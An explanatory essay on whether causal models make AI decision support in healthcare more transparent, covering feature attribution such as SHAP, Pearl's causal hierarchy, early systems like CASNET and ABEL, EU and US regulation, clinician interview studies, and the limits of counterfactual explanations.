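# Whether causal models make AI decision support in healthcare more transparent

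## The claim, its parts and the terms it uses

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a risk estimate, a diagnosis or a recommendation for a particular patient. Many of these systems now use predictive models, which estimate an outcome from patterns in earlier patients' records without identifying what causes it. A predictive model can be accurate and still give the clinician only a number, without reasons she could check. Some researchers propose using causal models instead, which represent causes and effects and can estimate what a treatment would change. They argue that clinicians would then see the basis for the advice.

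*Causality in Explainable AI*, an article by CHAI, a British research hub on causal methods in healthcare, illustrates the difficulty with an AI system that flags a patient as at risk of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. An explanation tool lists low blood pressure as the leading factor. The example raises the question of what the clinician has learned from this explanation.

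She has learned that the blood pressure reading raised the model's score more than any other input, provided the tool reports the model faithfully. Her only new information about the patient is the risk estimate, which is only as reliable as the model's record on similar patients. She already had the blood pressure reading. CHAI worries that she will conclude from the two that sepsis has made the pressure fall and that treatment is therefore urgent. That may well be true, but a patient who is bleeding, or who has taken too many blood pressure tablets, can have the same reading, and the tool could list it in the same way. She also has no direct information about what to do, because neither the score nor the list of factors compares giving antibiotics now with giving them in three hours.

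### Explaining the model and explaining the disease

The tool in this case gives a model explanation, an account of why the model produced its output. The clinician is tempted to read it as a causal explanation, an account of what brought about the patient's condition and so of what would change it. Feature attribution is a common kind of model explanation that assigns each input a share of the output (SHAP is the best-known method).

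The part of an image that leads a model to its classification need not be a cause of the disease, as a brain-imaging example from CHAI shows. Researchers trained a model to recognise a type of brain cancer in scans, then applied ReX, a tool that finds the parts of an image sufficient to produce the model's classification. On two scans that the model classified correctly, ReX picked out the tumour in one and the patient's eyeball in the other. The eyeball did not cause the cancer, but the model had learned to use some pattern in the training images that went along with cancer.

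The explanation was useful there because it exposed a fault. ReX is even causal in a sense, because it identifies what caused the classification. A tool's makers can therefore truthfully call its explanations causal when those explanations concern only the model, but the argument for causal models in medicine requires a causal account of the disease.

A black box is a model whose path from input to output a person cannot follow. *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Agard, Roman and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition under which a model is a black box if the observer either does not know its internal elements or knows them but cannot interpret them. Publishing a model fixes only the first problem, so a neural network with millions of weights remains a black box even if anyone can download it.

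Transparency is how far the people concerned can see and check what a system's output is based on. US law contains a similar idea. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the criteria for exempting some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One is that the maker must intend the software to let health professionals "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts also use the word more broadly. In the FDA's 2024 announcement, *CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Transparency of Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, effective transparency means communicating whatever could affect risks and outcomes to everyone who deals with the device, including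 patients and payers. A clear leaflet on how well a black box performed in testing would partly meet this broader definition, but it would not let anyone check the reasons behind an individual patient's result, which is what advocates of causal models promise.

### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that run from cause to effect and never form a loop. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind much of the terminology, uses a small medical example in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (2019). Its three variables are a drug, recovery, and the patient's gender. One arrow runs from the drug to recovery, and two more run from gender to the drug and to recovery.

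A confounder is a common cause of two variables. Suppose men take a drug more often than women and also recover more often, whether or not they take it. Gender is then a confounder, and people who took the drug will recover more often than people who did not, even if the drug does nothing. A model that only has to predict recovery can use this pattern, but a doctor would be wrong to prescribe the drug because of it.

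The arrows missing from this graph matter as much as the ones in it. Whoever drew it assumed that only gender affects both who takes the drug and who recovers. If doctors also gave the drug mainly to patients with milder cases, the graph would be wrong, but a reader who knew the ward could at least spot the omission.

A mediator is a step on the path between cause and effect. Patil, Szolovits and Schwartz (1981), in *Causal Understanding of Patient Illness in Medical Diagnosis*, describe how diarrhoea causes loss of fluid from the lower gut, which causes dehydration. Fluid loss is the mediator, and a doctor who replaces the fluid as fast as the patient loses it prevents dehydration without curing the diarrhoea.

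A collider is a common effect of two variables, and selecting patients by it creates an association between its causes. Blood potassium is an example, because diarrhoea and vomiting both lower it. Patil and colleagues consider a patient whose potassium is too low for her known diarrhoea to explain, which points to unreported vomiting. Even if the two complaints occurred independently (in fact, a stomach infection often causes both), they would be associated among patients with very low potassium, because the milder the diarrhoea, the more likely it is that something else, such as vomiting, contributed.

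In the sepsis case, low blood pressure occupies two of these positions. It is a common effect of sepsis and bleeding, and also a step between sepsis and organ damage, so a drug that raises the pressure may protect the kidneys without treating the infection. A feature attribution gives blood pressure a single number, which cannot represent these relationships.

### Three kinds of question

Pearl sorts questions by what it takes to answer them. The table applies his scheme to sepsis.

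| Question | Notation | In the sepsis case | What an answer requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes with what? | $P(y \mid x)$ | How likely is sepsis in a patient with this blood pressure? | Records of similar patients |
| What happens if we act? | $P(y \mid do(x))$ | How likely is survival if we start antibiotics now? | A randomised trial, or records together with causal assumptions |
| What would have happened to this patient? | $P(y_x \mid x', y')$ | She had antibiotics late and died. Would she have lived had she had them early? | In general, the function by which each variable depends on its causes, and the distribution of the unmeasured influences |

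The term $do(x)$ marks an intervention, in which somebody sets the variable from outside instead of observing its value. Pearl and Russell's handbook article *Bayesian Networks* explains the difference with a garden sprinkler. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is probably dry, but someone who decides to turn it on learns nothing about the season from doing so. In the graph, turning it on deletes the arrow from season to sprinkler and leaves the other arrows in place. Likewise, a doctor who reads that a patient received a drug to raise blood pressure can infer that the patient was very ill, but giving the drug herself does not change how ill the patient was beforehand.

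Collecting more data of the same kind does not answer the questions in the next row of the table. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proved that data on one kind of question virtually always leave the next kind undetermined. The gender example shows this for the step from observation to action. For the step from action to the individual patient, suppose that in a perfect trial half the patients given a drug survive, as do half of those not given it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. The results fit both possibilities equally well, but a patient who took the drug and died would have died without it in the first case and lived in the second.

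The last row concerns a counterfactual, which is what would have happened to this same patient had something been different. This can be confused with a "counterfactual explanation", the term designers of explanation tools use for a statement of what change to the inputs would have changed the model's output. For instance, a blood pressure ten points higher would have kept the sepsis score below the alarm threshold. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) distinguishes this use from the causal one. The explanation describes how the model behaves, and raising the patient's blood pressure by ten points might silence the alarm without curing the sepsis.

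Pearl's framework is one of several formal languages for causation. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) compares three frameworks, starting from the premise that any causal inference requires assumptions beyond those needed to describe associations. A causal graph is one way to state these assumptions.

### Where the idea came from

Causal networks entered medical software in the 1970s, for reasons similar to those given today. Kulikowski and Weiss (1982) recall in *Representation of Expert Knowledge for Consultation* that a group at Rutgers University had noticed physicians were uneasy with systems based strictly on formal mathematical inference. The group built CASNET, a consultation program for glaucoma, around a network of internal disease states joined by cause-and-effect links of varying strength. In one link, raised pressure in the eye usually causes cupping of the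 optic disc. The full program had more than 100 states and 400 tests. The group chose glaucoma partly because doctors understood its mechanisms fairly well and partly because the disease mostly stays within one small organ.

At a 1976 ophthalmology meeting, the group invited visitors to try the program on their own difficult cases. Of the 44 who rated its clinical proficiency, 77% called it expert or very competent and 5%, two people, called it inadequate. Both had entered cases in which a disease other than glaucoma played a large part, and the program failed on them because its builders had left that disease out of the network. These ratings are opinions from people who stopped at an exhibit, so they cannot show that patients did better.

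ABEL, which Patil and colleagues developed for disorders of the body's salts and acidity, was partly a criticism of CASNET. They thought CASNET used its causal network mainly to pass numerical weights from one state to the next, whereas a proper explanation should follow a chain of cause and effect. ABEL assembled a causal account of the individual patient at five levels of detail, from the loss of particular salts up to named syndromes. *Modeling Knowledge of the Patient in Acid-Base and Electrolyte Disorders* (Patil, Szolovits and Schwartz, 1982) already makes the transparency argument in nearly its present words. It says that a program that cannot explain itself "appears as a 'black box'", which nobody can properly examine or correct and which doctors will distrust. The same chapter concedes that research on explanations users could follow was not an immediate goal of the project.

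In a 1985 conference paper, Pearl used the name "Bayesian networks" for graphs in which each variable has a table of probabilities given the variables that point to it. In a 2016 interview, *Engines of Evidence*, he recalled that the rule-based expert systems of the time had modelled the experts "instead of modeling the disease". He said transparency was one of the main selling points of Bayesian networks, and that deep learning was losing that transparency.

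However, a Bayesian network need not be causal. Pearl and Russell give the example of two networks, one with an arrow from fire to smoke and the other with an arrow from smoke to fire. With suitable probability tables, both can reproduce any set of records about fire and smoke exactly. Only the first correctly predicts that turning on a smoke machine does not make a fire more likely. A causal Bayesian network is a causal graph with a probability table or function for each variable given its direct causes. Pearl's later work, above all a 1995 paper and a 2000 book, supplied the rules for these networks.

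### The argument in five conditions

Recent advocates make different claims. Agard and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks for predicting sepsis because clinicians can see how each finding changes the probability, and they accept that these networks may be causal or merely predictive. Pearl claims that causal diagrams and their logic can overcome the problem of black boxes. Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu (2025), in *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare*, want models that estimate a treatment's effect on a particular patient and whose reasoning clinicians can examine, but the models they review are neural networks arranged on a graph.

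So the same term covers two properties, and a model can have one without the other. A network with its arrows reversed may be easy to read but useless for choosing a treatment. A neural network that respects a causal graph may estimate treatment effects well, even though the calculation inside each node is as opaque as before. Causal models make decision support more transparent in a way that helps patients only if five conditions hold.

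1. Someone needs more than the output. This is disputed. Pearl reports the opposing view that people get by with brains they do not understand, and CHAI lists a medical version, that evidence-based medicine goes by results and does not necessarily need mechanisms.
2. Explanations of predictive models do not meet that need. Much depends on which need it is. An attribution can reveal that a model is looking at an eyeball, and cannot by itself show whether a drug will help.
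3. A causal model can answer questions about treatment and show its reasoning. It has to do both, for the reason just given.
4. The graph and the estimates are close enough to the truth for the decision at hand. Data may be unable to settle this: Pearl notes that no records of drug, gender and recovery could contradict his three-variable graph. Mesinovic and colleagues warn of "causal-washing", the use of causal vocabulary without the evidence to support it.
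5. Clinicians understand what the system shows them and decide better as a result. When Pearl writes of transparency he has analysts in mind, people with time to ask whether each assumption is plausible. A doctor on a night shift is in a different position. Agard and colleagues argue that Bayesian networks match the way clinicians reason, but theirs is a perspective article and does not test whether clinicians reason better with one.

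The consequences depend on which part of the claim fails. If nobody needs more than the output, a well-tested black box is enough, and the extra work of building a causal model is justified only if it improves treatment estimates. If the causal graph is wrong, the clinician may be worse off than with a risk score alone, because she might trust a diagram that resembles her own reasoning when she would have been cautious about an unexplained number.

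## Who needs an explanation from clinical AI, and for what

The case for causal models assumes that someone needs more from a clinical AI system than its output. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes a radiologist with this need. Her software gives an 87% probability that a nodule in a patient's lung is malignant, and a heat map shows which part of the scan it relied on. When the patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, the radiologist realises she cannot say.

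A surgeon deciding whether to operate, an auditor checking the software and a lawyer acting for the patient would also want more than "87%", but each would want something different. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, recommend that anyone evaluating an explanation name the user, the task and the decision it is meant to support. Doing so shows that several of these needs have little to do with the causes of disease.

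### What each purpose requires

To catch an error in a single case, a clinician needs something she can compare with the patient. This can be fairly simple with health records. In *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) give the example of a model explanation that singles out a patient's body mass index and glucose. A doctor can check both values and consider whether the prediction makes sense given them. They concede that images are harder, because a highlighted kidney-shaped area does not show that the model recognised a kidney.

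A doctor also needs to know exactly what the output means. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) discusses models that predict acute kidney injury, a rapid loss of kidney function. A review of these models found 44 definitions of the condition. Most of the models supposedly followed the same international standard, but most versions of it left out urine output, the part of the standard that best predicts how the patient will fare. A doctor who receives an alert from one of these models cannot tell which condition it predicts or what she should do about it. Publishing the definition would solve this problem without a causal model.

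To choose a treatment, a clinician has to compare what would happen to the patient under each option, which a risk score does not show. She does not necessarily need to know how the treatment works, because a randomised trial can show that a drug saves lives even when its mechanism is unknown. Effects and mechanisms are both causal information, but people who argue about whether doctors need causal explanations often have only one of them in mind.

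For patients, Ankolekar suggests an explanation that covers what the system recommends and for which decision, how confident it is in practical terms, its known weaknesses, and the alternatives. More technical detail would probably not help, since between 22% and 58% of EU citizens already report difficulty finding, understanding or using the health information they need. Most of Ankolekar's list concerns the system, but a patient comparing the alternatives needs to know what each would do for her, which is again a question about treatment effects.

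An auditor looks for patterns across many patients. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large database of patient records. One of its strong predictors was a visit from a priest. The model may have been accurate, but its predictions could go wrong at a hospital where priests visit everyone, or where nobody calls them. To spot this, the auditor needs to know which inputs the model relies on and how well it performs in different groups and hospitals. She also needs some causal knowledge, namely that staff call a priest because they think the patient is dying, but anyone who works on the ward can tell her that.

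Assigning responsibility after a patient is harmed mostly requires records. A hospital or court will want to know what the system displayed, what the clinician knew about its reliability, and who decided to install it and on what evidence. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) discusses a proposal for "institutional explanations", which cover the design decisions behind a system and the reasons for trusting the company that made it. But neither the records nor an account of how the model works can settle whether the advice harmed the patient, which is a counterfactual question.

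### The case that accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine does not meet the standard that critics set for AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it relieved pain. In a passage that Pierce and colleagues quote, London writes that medicine's knowledge of underlying causal systems "is in its infancy", and that doctors often learn from experience that a treatment works well before anyone can explain why. He concludes that accuracy matters more than explanation in such a field, and that regulators should restrict each system to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate and reliable.

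A plausible causal explanation can also lead doctors to choose a harmful treatment. Doctors used to give dopamine to patients at risk of acute kidney injury because it increases urine production, and the physiology suggested that it would protect the kidneys. Trials then linked it to more kidney injury and more deaths, as Pierce and colleagues recount. Doctors would have made a better decision from the trial results alone than from the causal explanation. Showing clinicians a causal explanation therefore does not necessarily improve their decisions by itself.

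Abgrall and colleagues add that clinicians are not held to the same standard of explanation. An intensive care doctor decides whom to admit partly by intuition and may not be able to say what that intuition is based on. Patients may not mind a lack of explanation much either. In a study that Abgrall and colleagues cite, members of the public put accuracy ahead of explanation for medical tasks such as diagnosing a stroke, but gave explanation more weight in areas such as criminal justice.

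Ghassemi and co-authors reached a similar position in 2021 by criticising the explanations available. According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi's group accepts that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour, but not that they help with a single patient. The user often cannot tell whether the explanation of one result is sensible, so she falls back on intuition. Hatherley and colleagues report that Ghassemi's group also points out that explaining how a model reached its output does not show that the output is true. The group prefers to rely on thorough validation, which means testing the model on patients whose data were not used to train it.

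Pierce and colleagues try to be fair to both sides by distinguishing between current and future patients. They argue that a clinician in a busy intensive care unit is justified in following a system that is more accurate than any other tool she has, even if its data have no causal connection to the outcome. Causal understanding matters for improving care over the longer term. For example, a model that has learned to use the type of X-ray machine as a clue to lung disease may fail at another hospital. Researchers who know which factors cause the disease can build a model that is more likely to work there. Even then, Pierce and colleagues would want a trial before anyone relied on the new model, because of cases like dopamine.

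### Accuracy at what?

Some replies address the comparison with drugs. Pierce and colleagues cite the objection that aspirin works the same way from year to year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Cinà and colleagues note that medicine demands some understanding of complex tools. For example, only trained specialists may operate radiography machines, because the machines can fail in ways that somebody has to control. They also think developers can use both validation and explanation instead of choosing between them. They say that developers discard most models before any clinical test because explanation techniques show them to be clinically implausible. Discarding these models early helps developers, since trials are slow and expensive, but it does not show that a doctor at the bedside needs an explanation.

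A more serious problem is that "accuracy" can mean either forecasting outcomes correctly or estimating the effects of treatment correctly. Doctors who prescribed aspirin didn't know its mechanism, but they had good evidence that it had an effect. Validating a predictive model provides evidence that its forecasts match what happened, but not evidence about the effects of any action. London's own rule is consistent with this distinction, since a system that has passed a test of forecasting has not passed a test of choosing treatments. His argument therefore shows that doctors can do without mechanisms, but not that they can do without causal information.

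Pierce and colleagues give an example from sepsis. Patients with sepsis who develop acute kidney injury die more often than those who do not, so kidney injury helps to predict death. Now suppose that someone invented a drug that prevented the kidney injury completely. Nobody could work out from the association how many lives it would save, because sepsis also kills by other routes. (Using predictions to choose treatments can do actual harm, for instance when the records reflect care that the prediction would lead doctors to withhold.)

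Accuracy is hard even to define for a treatment recommendation. Developers can check a forecast of death against whether the patient died. But if a system recommends drug A over drug B, the records show how the patient did on only one of them, so they can't show which would have been better for that patient. Finding out whether the recommendations are good requires a trial or causal assumptions.

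Whether accuracy is enough for today's patient depends on what is already known about the treatment. In Pierce and colleagues' account, a physician reasons that a treatment will work because the patient belongs to a certain class. An accurate model can identify the class, but evidence that the treatment works for that class has to come from elsewhere, usually a trial. If a good trial exists and the patient resembles its participants, a reliable diagnosis is enough and a causal model would add little. The need for a causal model is greater when nobody has run the trial, or when the patient is older or sicker than the participants. Clinicians often face both situations.

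### What better performance changes

The systems have improved much since London wrote. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents, acting as a panel of doctors, question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, against 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% against 47%. Park (2026), reporting for the Korean outlet iNews24, adds that there were 304 hard cases and that physicians without reference materials got 22% right.

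On these figures, physicians who ignore a system because they cannot follow its reasoning would miss many correct diagnoses. Suppose that the 83% and the 36% apply to the same 100 hard cases. The system is wrong in 17 of them. Even if the physician is right in all 17, she is right in only 19 of the other 83, which leaves 64 cases where the system is right and she is wrong. So when exactly one of them is right, it is the system at least 79% of the time. If a rule made designers give up much of this accuracy for a readable model, patients would get fewer correct diagnoses.

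The comparison is limited because the tests were simulations and did not measure whether patients did better, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. Park also reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the physicians in the study were generalists, while hospitals normally send such difficult cases to specialists or teams. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

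The results also weaken the argument that explanations help physicians catch a system's errors. A physician who would have diagnosed only 36 of the 100 cases herself probably can't pick out the system's 17 errors by comparing its reasons with her own judgement. The errors still matter, but finding them may take a further test or a specialist. A readable debate between AI agents doesn't solve this problem either, because clinicians can rate a system's stated reasoning highly without learning whether it reflects the computation behind the answer. Stan and colleagues draw this distinction between stated reasoning and computation for language models in general.

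A diagnosis, however, contains more causal information than a risk score. A diagnosis of sepsis identifies the cause of a patient's fever and low blood pressure, and it often points to a treatment that trials have already tested. A doctor with a reliable diagnosis may therefore need less from a causal model than a doctor with a sepsis score. This does not affect the argument about treatment, because the 83% measures how often the system named the right disease, not how well it chose between therapies.

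### What the law requires

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Abgrall and colleagues note that the Act does not set a specific level of explainability. It relies on documentation and information for users instead of requiring explanation tools. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions. The organisation using the system must clearly explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

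Ankolekar reads the Act as giving patients a legal basis to ask about AI-driven recommendations, but notes that it does not define a meaningful explanation in clinical practice. The right in Article 86 applies only to uses listed in an annex to the Act, which include emergency triage and decisions on eligibility for public healthcare. The list does not include diagnostic software that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device.

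Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 and the duties for the listed uses apply from 2 August 2026, and the duties for AI in medical devices apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties to no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products such as medical devices. As of December 2026, Article 13 does not yet bind makers of AI medical devices on either timetable.

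Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, provides safeguards against decisions "based solely on automated processing", including meaningful information about the logic involved. In most hospitals a clinician formally makes the decision, so the article usually does not apply. Ankolekar calls this a paradox, because the human oversight that protects patients may also weaken their claim to an explanation.

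In the United States, the main provision is the exemption for decision support software whose basis a health professional can independently review. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. A black box that fails this condition can still be sold, but as a regulated medical device. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should assess and monitor devices that use generative AI. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency hopes to finalise its guidance on AI-enabled devices over the coming year.

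Neither the EU provisions nor the US exemption requires causal information. A hospital could probably satisfy Article 86 by telling a patient that the triage software ranked her as less urgent mainly because of her pulse and age. The US condition concerns the basis of a recommendation, which could be a statistical association. A maker might find it easier to comply using a causal model, but the law gives it no reason to prefer one to a well-documented predictive model.

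### What clinicians ask for

Two interview studies published in 2026 suggest that clinicians care more about what to do with an output than about how the model produced it. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output within their normal work, while the experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures.

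For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units, also in 2024. The participants saw a prototype that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead, with explanations from two methods that disagreed about the main factors. The disagreement did not bother them much as long as the alert was right. Six of the 14 said they would trust an accurate prediction more than an accurate explanation. One senior nurse said a warning should be taken seriously even with a poor explanation, because finding out what was wrong was the staff's job.

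This apparent support for London is limited because the researchers deliberately chose cases in which the alert was correct. The interviews therefore cannot show how clinicians would cope with a false alert and a convincing explanation. Participants also thought explanations were more useful to junior staff and in complicated cases, and that people would need them less as they got used to a reliable tool.

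When Rahman and colleagues asked what would help, ten participants wanted information they could act on, such as trends in breathing rate or blood pressure. Nine wanted the patient's history taken into account, and six wanted to know how certain the prediction was. Only three asked for an analysis of why the patient might be deteriorating. One of them, a junior nurse, wanted an alert that pointed to sepsis instead of just reporting a temperature or heart rate. This nurse was asking for an explanation of the patient's condition, which a good diagnostic model might provide just as well as a causal graph would.

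Both samples are small, and neither study tested a causal model. The participants wanted information they could act on, which fits the case for estimating treatment effects, but they might not accept such estimates from software. A senior doctor in the Australian study would trust the prototype to list the patients to see first, but not to choose drugs or doses.

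## What explanations of predictive models show and where they mislead

The Australian intensive care staff saw two explanation methods list different main factors for the same alert. Working out an attribution by hand shows how that can happen, and why the staff could not have learned what to treat from either list.

### How feature attribution divides up a score

A feature attribution takes the difference between one patient's score and the average score and divides it among the model's inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which does this with a rule Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a payout among players who earned it together.

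The calculation begins with no information about the patient, when the expected score is just the average. It then adds the patient's inputs one at a time and records how far each one moves the expected score. An input's contribution can depend on which others came before it, so the calculation covers every possible order and takes the mean. The credit for input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

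Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, $S$ is a set of inputs already added, and $v(S)$ is the expected score given only those inputs. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

Suppose a model predicts kidney disease from two facts. The predicted risk is 0.10, plus 0.20 if the patient is on insulin, plus 0.10 if the patient has hypertension. Half of all patients are on insulin and half have hypertension, independently, so the average predicted risk is 0.25. A patient with both has a predicted risk of 0.40, which is 0.15 above the average, and this difference is to be divided between the two facts.

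| Order of adding inputs | Contribution of insulin | Contribution of hypertension |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin, then hypertension | 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10 | 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05 |
| Hypertension, then insulin | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 | 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05 |

Insulin therefore gets a credit of 0.10 and hypertension 0.05. Together with the average of 0.25, they add up to the patient's score exactly.

A clinician could easily take this as a reason to reconsider the insulin. If the patient stopped taking it, the score would fall from 0.40 to 0.20. (The fall is twice the credit because the credit compares the patient with the average, and half of all patients are on insulin.) But the patient's kidneys would be no healthier, because the damage comes from the diabetes that the insulin treats. Stopping the insulin could make the diabetes much worse.

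When inputs are related, the credits depend on how $v(S)$ is calculated, even for the same model, patient and score. Suppose instead that the patients on insulin are exactly the ones with hypertension. One way to calculate $v(S)$ is to keep treating the two inputs as independent. This again gives credits of 0.10 and 0.05, but it averages over patients who don't exist, such as those on insulin with normal blood pressure. The other way is to infer each input from the other. Whichever input is added first then raises the expected score to 0.40 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.075.

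Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the score satisfies three reasonable conditions, but the proof takes the definition of $v(S)$ as given. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that no attribution is free of such assumptions. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

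A list of credits can also hide how inputs work together. Suppose a model predicts bleeding with certainty if a patient takes both of two drugs and rules it out otherwise. If half of patients take each drug, independently of the other, a patient on both gets a credit of 0.375 for each drug. These credits don't show that stopping either drug would bring the score down to zero.

### A simulation in which the causes are known

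Nobody knows the full causal structure behind real patients' data, so it is hard to prove that an explanation misleads. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated patients instead. In their simulation, smoking causes hypertension, which causes kidney disease. Age also causes kidney disease, and both age and kidney disease make a hospital stay more likely. Diabetes causes kidney disease and leads doctors to prescribe insulin.

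An XGBoost model, which combines many small decision trees, learned from 20,000 cases to diagnose kidney disease in hospital patients. It used smoking, hypertension, age and insulin, but had no information about diabetes. On 100,000 new cases its AUROC was 0.80, meaning that a patient with kidney disease had an 80% chance of scoring higher than a patient without it. The model was also well calibrated, so its predicted risks matched how often patients had the disease.

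The team then calculated SHAP values for everyone in the training data. Smoking had the least influence on the predictions, insulin had the most, and older patients got lower scores than younger ones, but none of these patterns is true of kidney disease itself.

Smoking looked unimportant because hypertension mediates its effect. In the simulation, smoking harms the kidneys only by raising blood pressure, so smoking status adds little to the predictions of a model that already includes blood pressure, even though a patient would still benefit from quitting.

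Age had the wrong sign because a hospital stay is a collider, and every patient in the data was in hospital. Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose 20% of 1,000 old people and 10% of 1,000 young people have kidney disease, and all of them go to hospital. Among the rest, 40% of the old and 5% of the young are in hospital for other reasons. The hospital then has 520 old patients, of whom 200 (38%) have kidney disease, and 145 young patients, of whom 100 (69%) have it. Age doubles the risk, yet in the hospital's records it appears to protect people. (A well-known pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk went wrong for a different reason, the extra care they received.)

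Insulin ranked as the most important predictor because the data did not include diabetes, a confounder, and the insulin prescription served as a stand-in for it. Carriero and colleagues expect that insulin would no longer be an important predictor if diabetes were included.

The simulation was designed to produce all three problems, so it cannot show how often real models have them. But it does weaken the case for a common practice mentioned in the last section, where developers discard models because their explanations look clinically implausible. A developer who saw age lowering the risk of kidney disease might well discard this model, although the pattern is real among hospital patients and the model would predict well in a similar hospital. An implausible explanation is a reason to find out where the pattern comes from, but it doesn't show that the predictions are bad.

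### Readable models have the same limit

One response to these problems is to replace black boxes with models simple enough to read. This removes any doubt about whether the explanation describes the model correctly. However, the insulin formula above is already such a model, and being able to see that it adds 0.20 for insulin does not make that number a treatment effect.

Epidemiologists call a version of this mistake the Table 2 fallacy. Medical papers often describe their patients in the first table and list a regression coefficient for each variable in the second. These coefficients usually don't all mean the same kind of thing, though readers tend to assume they do. Westreich and Greenland (2013) explain why in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, using a regression of stroke on HIV infection, smoking and age.

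A regression might predict stroke from age, smoking and HIV infection. If age and smoking both affect the chance of infection and of stroke, age affects smoking, and there are no other common causes, the coefficient for HIV represents its total effect on stroke. The coefficient for smoking covers only part of smoking's effect, because the regression holds HIV fixed and so leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making infection more likely. The coefficient for age leaves out any effect that works through smoking or HIV.

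If the example also includes an unmeasured factor that makes people more likely both to smoke and to have a stroke, the HIV coefficient is still right, because adjusting for smoking and age blocks every other route between HIV and stroke. The smoking coefficient is now confounded. The age coefficient is wrong too, although the unmeasured factor is unrelated to age. Age and the unmeasured factor both affect smoking, so adjusting for smoking creates an association between them, just as selecting hospital patients did in the simulation.

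A regression can estimate one effect correctly while the coefficients printed beside it are misleading. Carriero and colleagues point out that the assumptions needed for a causal reading typically hold for at most one variable in a model, such as the treatment. *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy* reports that publishing all the coefficients together is still common, and illustrates the problem with data on nearly three million births in California.

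### "Smallest change" explanations

Counterfactual explanations, which the first section distinguished from counterfactuals about the patient, seem closer to advice. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people the smallest change to their data that would have produced a different result. In its standard example, a loan applicant learns that the bank turned her down with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted her with £45,000. She can use this information without understanding the model.

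This kind of explanation works for loans because the bank's model makes the decision. If an applicant's income rises and the bank applies the same model, she gets the loan. In healthcare, changing the model's prediction doesn't change what happens to a patient's kidneys. Suppose the formula from earlier raises an alarm at any risk above 0.25. Removing hypertension from the patient's record would lower the score from 0.40 to 0.30, which is still above the threshold. The smallest change that would stop the alarm is taking the patient off insulin.

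Wachter and colleagues write that such statements describe what a system believes, which "need not reflect reality", and that producing them requires no causal knowledge. In one demonstration, they trained a neural network to score diabetes risk in women of Pima heritage. One explanation was that a woman would have scored 0.51 if her insulin level two hours into a test had been 154.3. The calculation holds her glucose and weight fixed while changing her insulin, though in the body these affect one another. Wachter and colleagues accept that doctors choosing an intervention might need explanations from an accurate causal model, but they think such models are hard to build and unnecessary for their own purpose of helping people understand and contest decisions.

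Even as a description of the model, a counterfactual explanation depends on what counts as a small change. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) notes that inputs on different scales are rarely comparable, so someone has to decide how many points of blood pressure equal one year of age. Wachter and colleagues ran into this problem with a model that predicted law students' performance. For a student with a grade average of 3.1, an entrance exam score of 39 and a slightly above-average prediction, they asked what small change would have made the prediction average. A simple measure of distance gave a grade average of 1.5 and almost the same exam score. Adjusting for how much each variable normally varies gave almost the same grade average and an exam score of 34.

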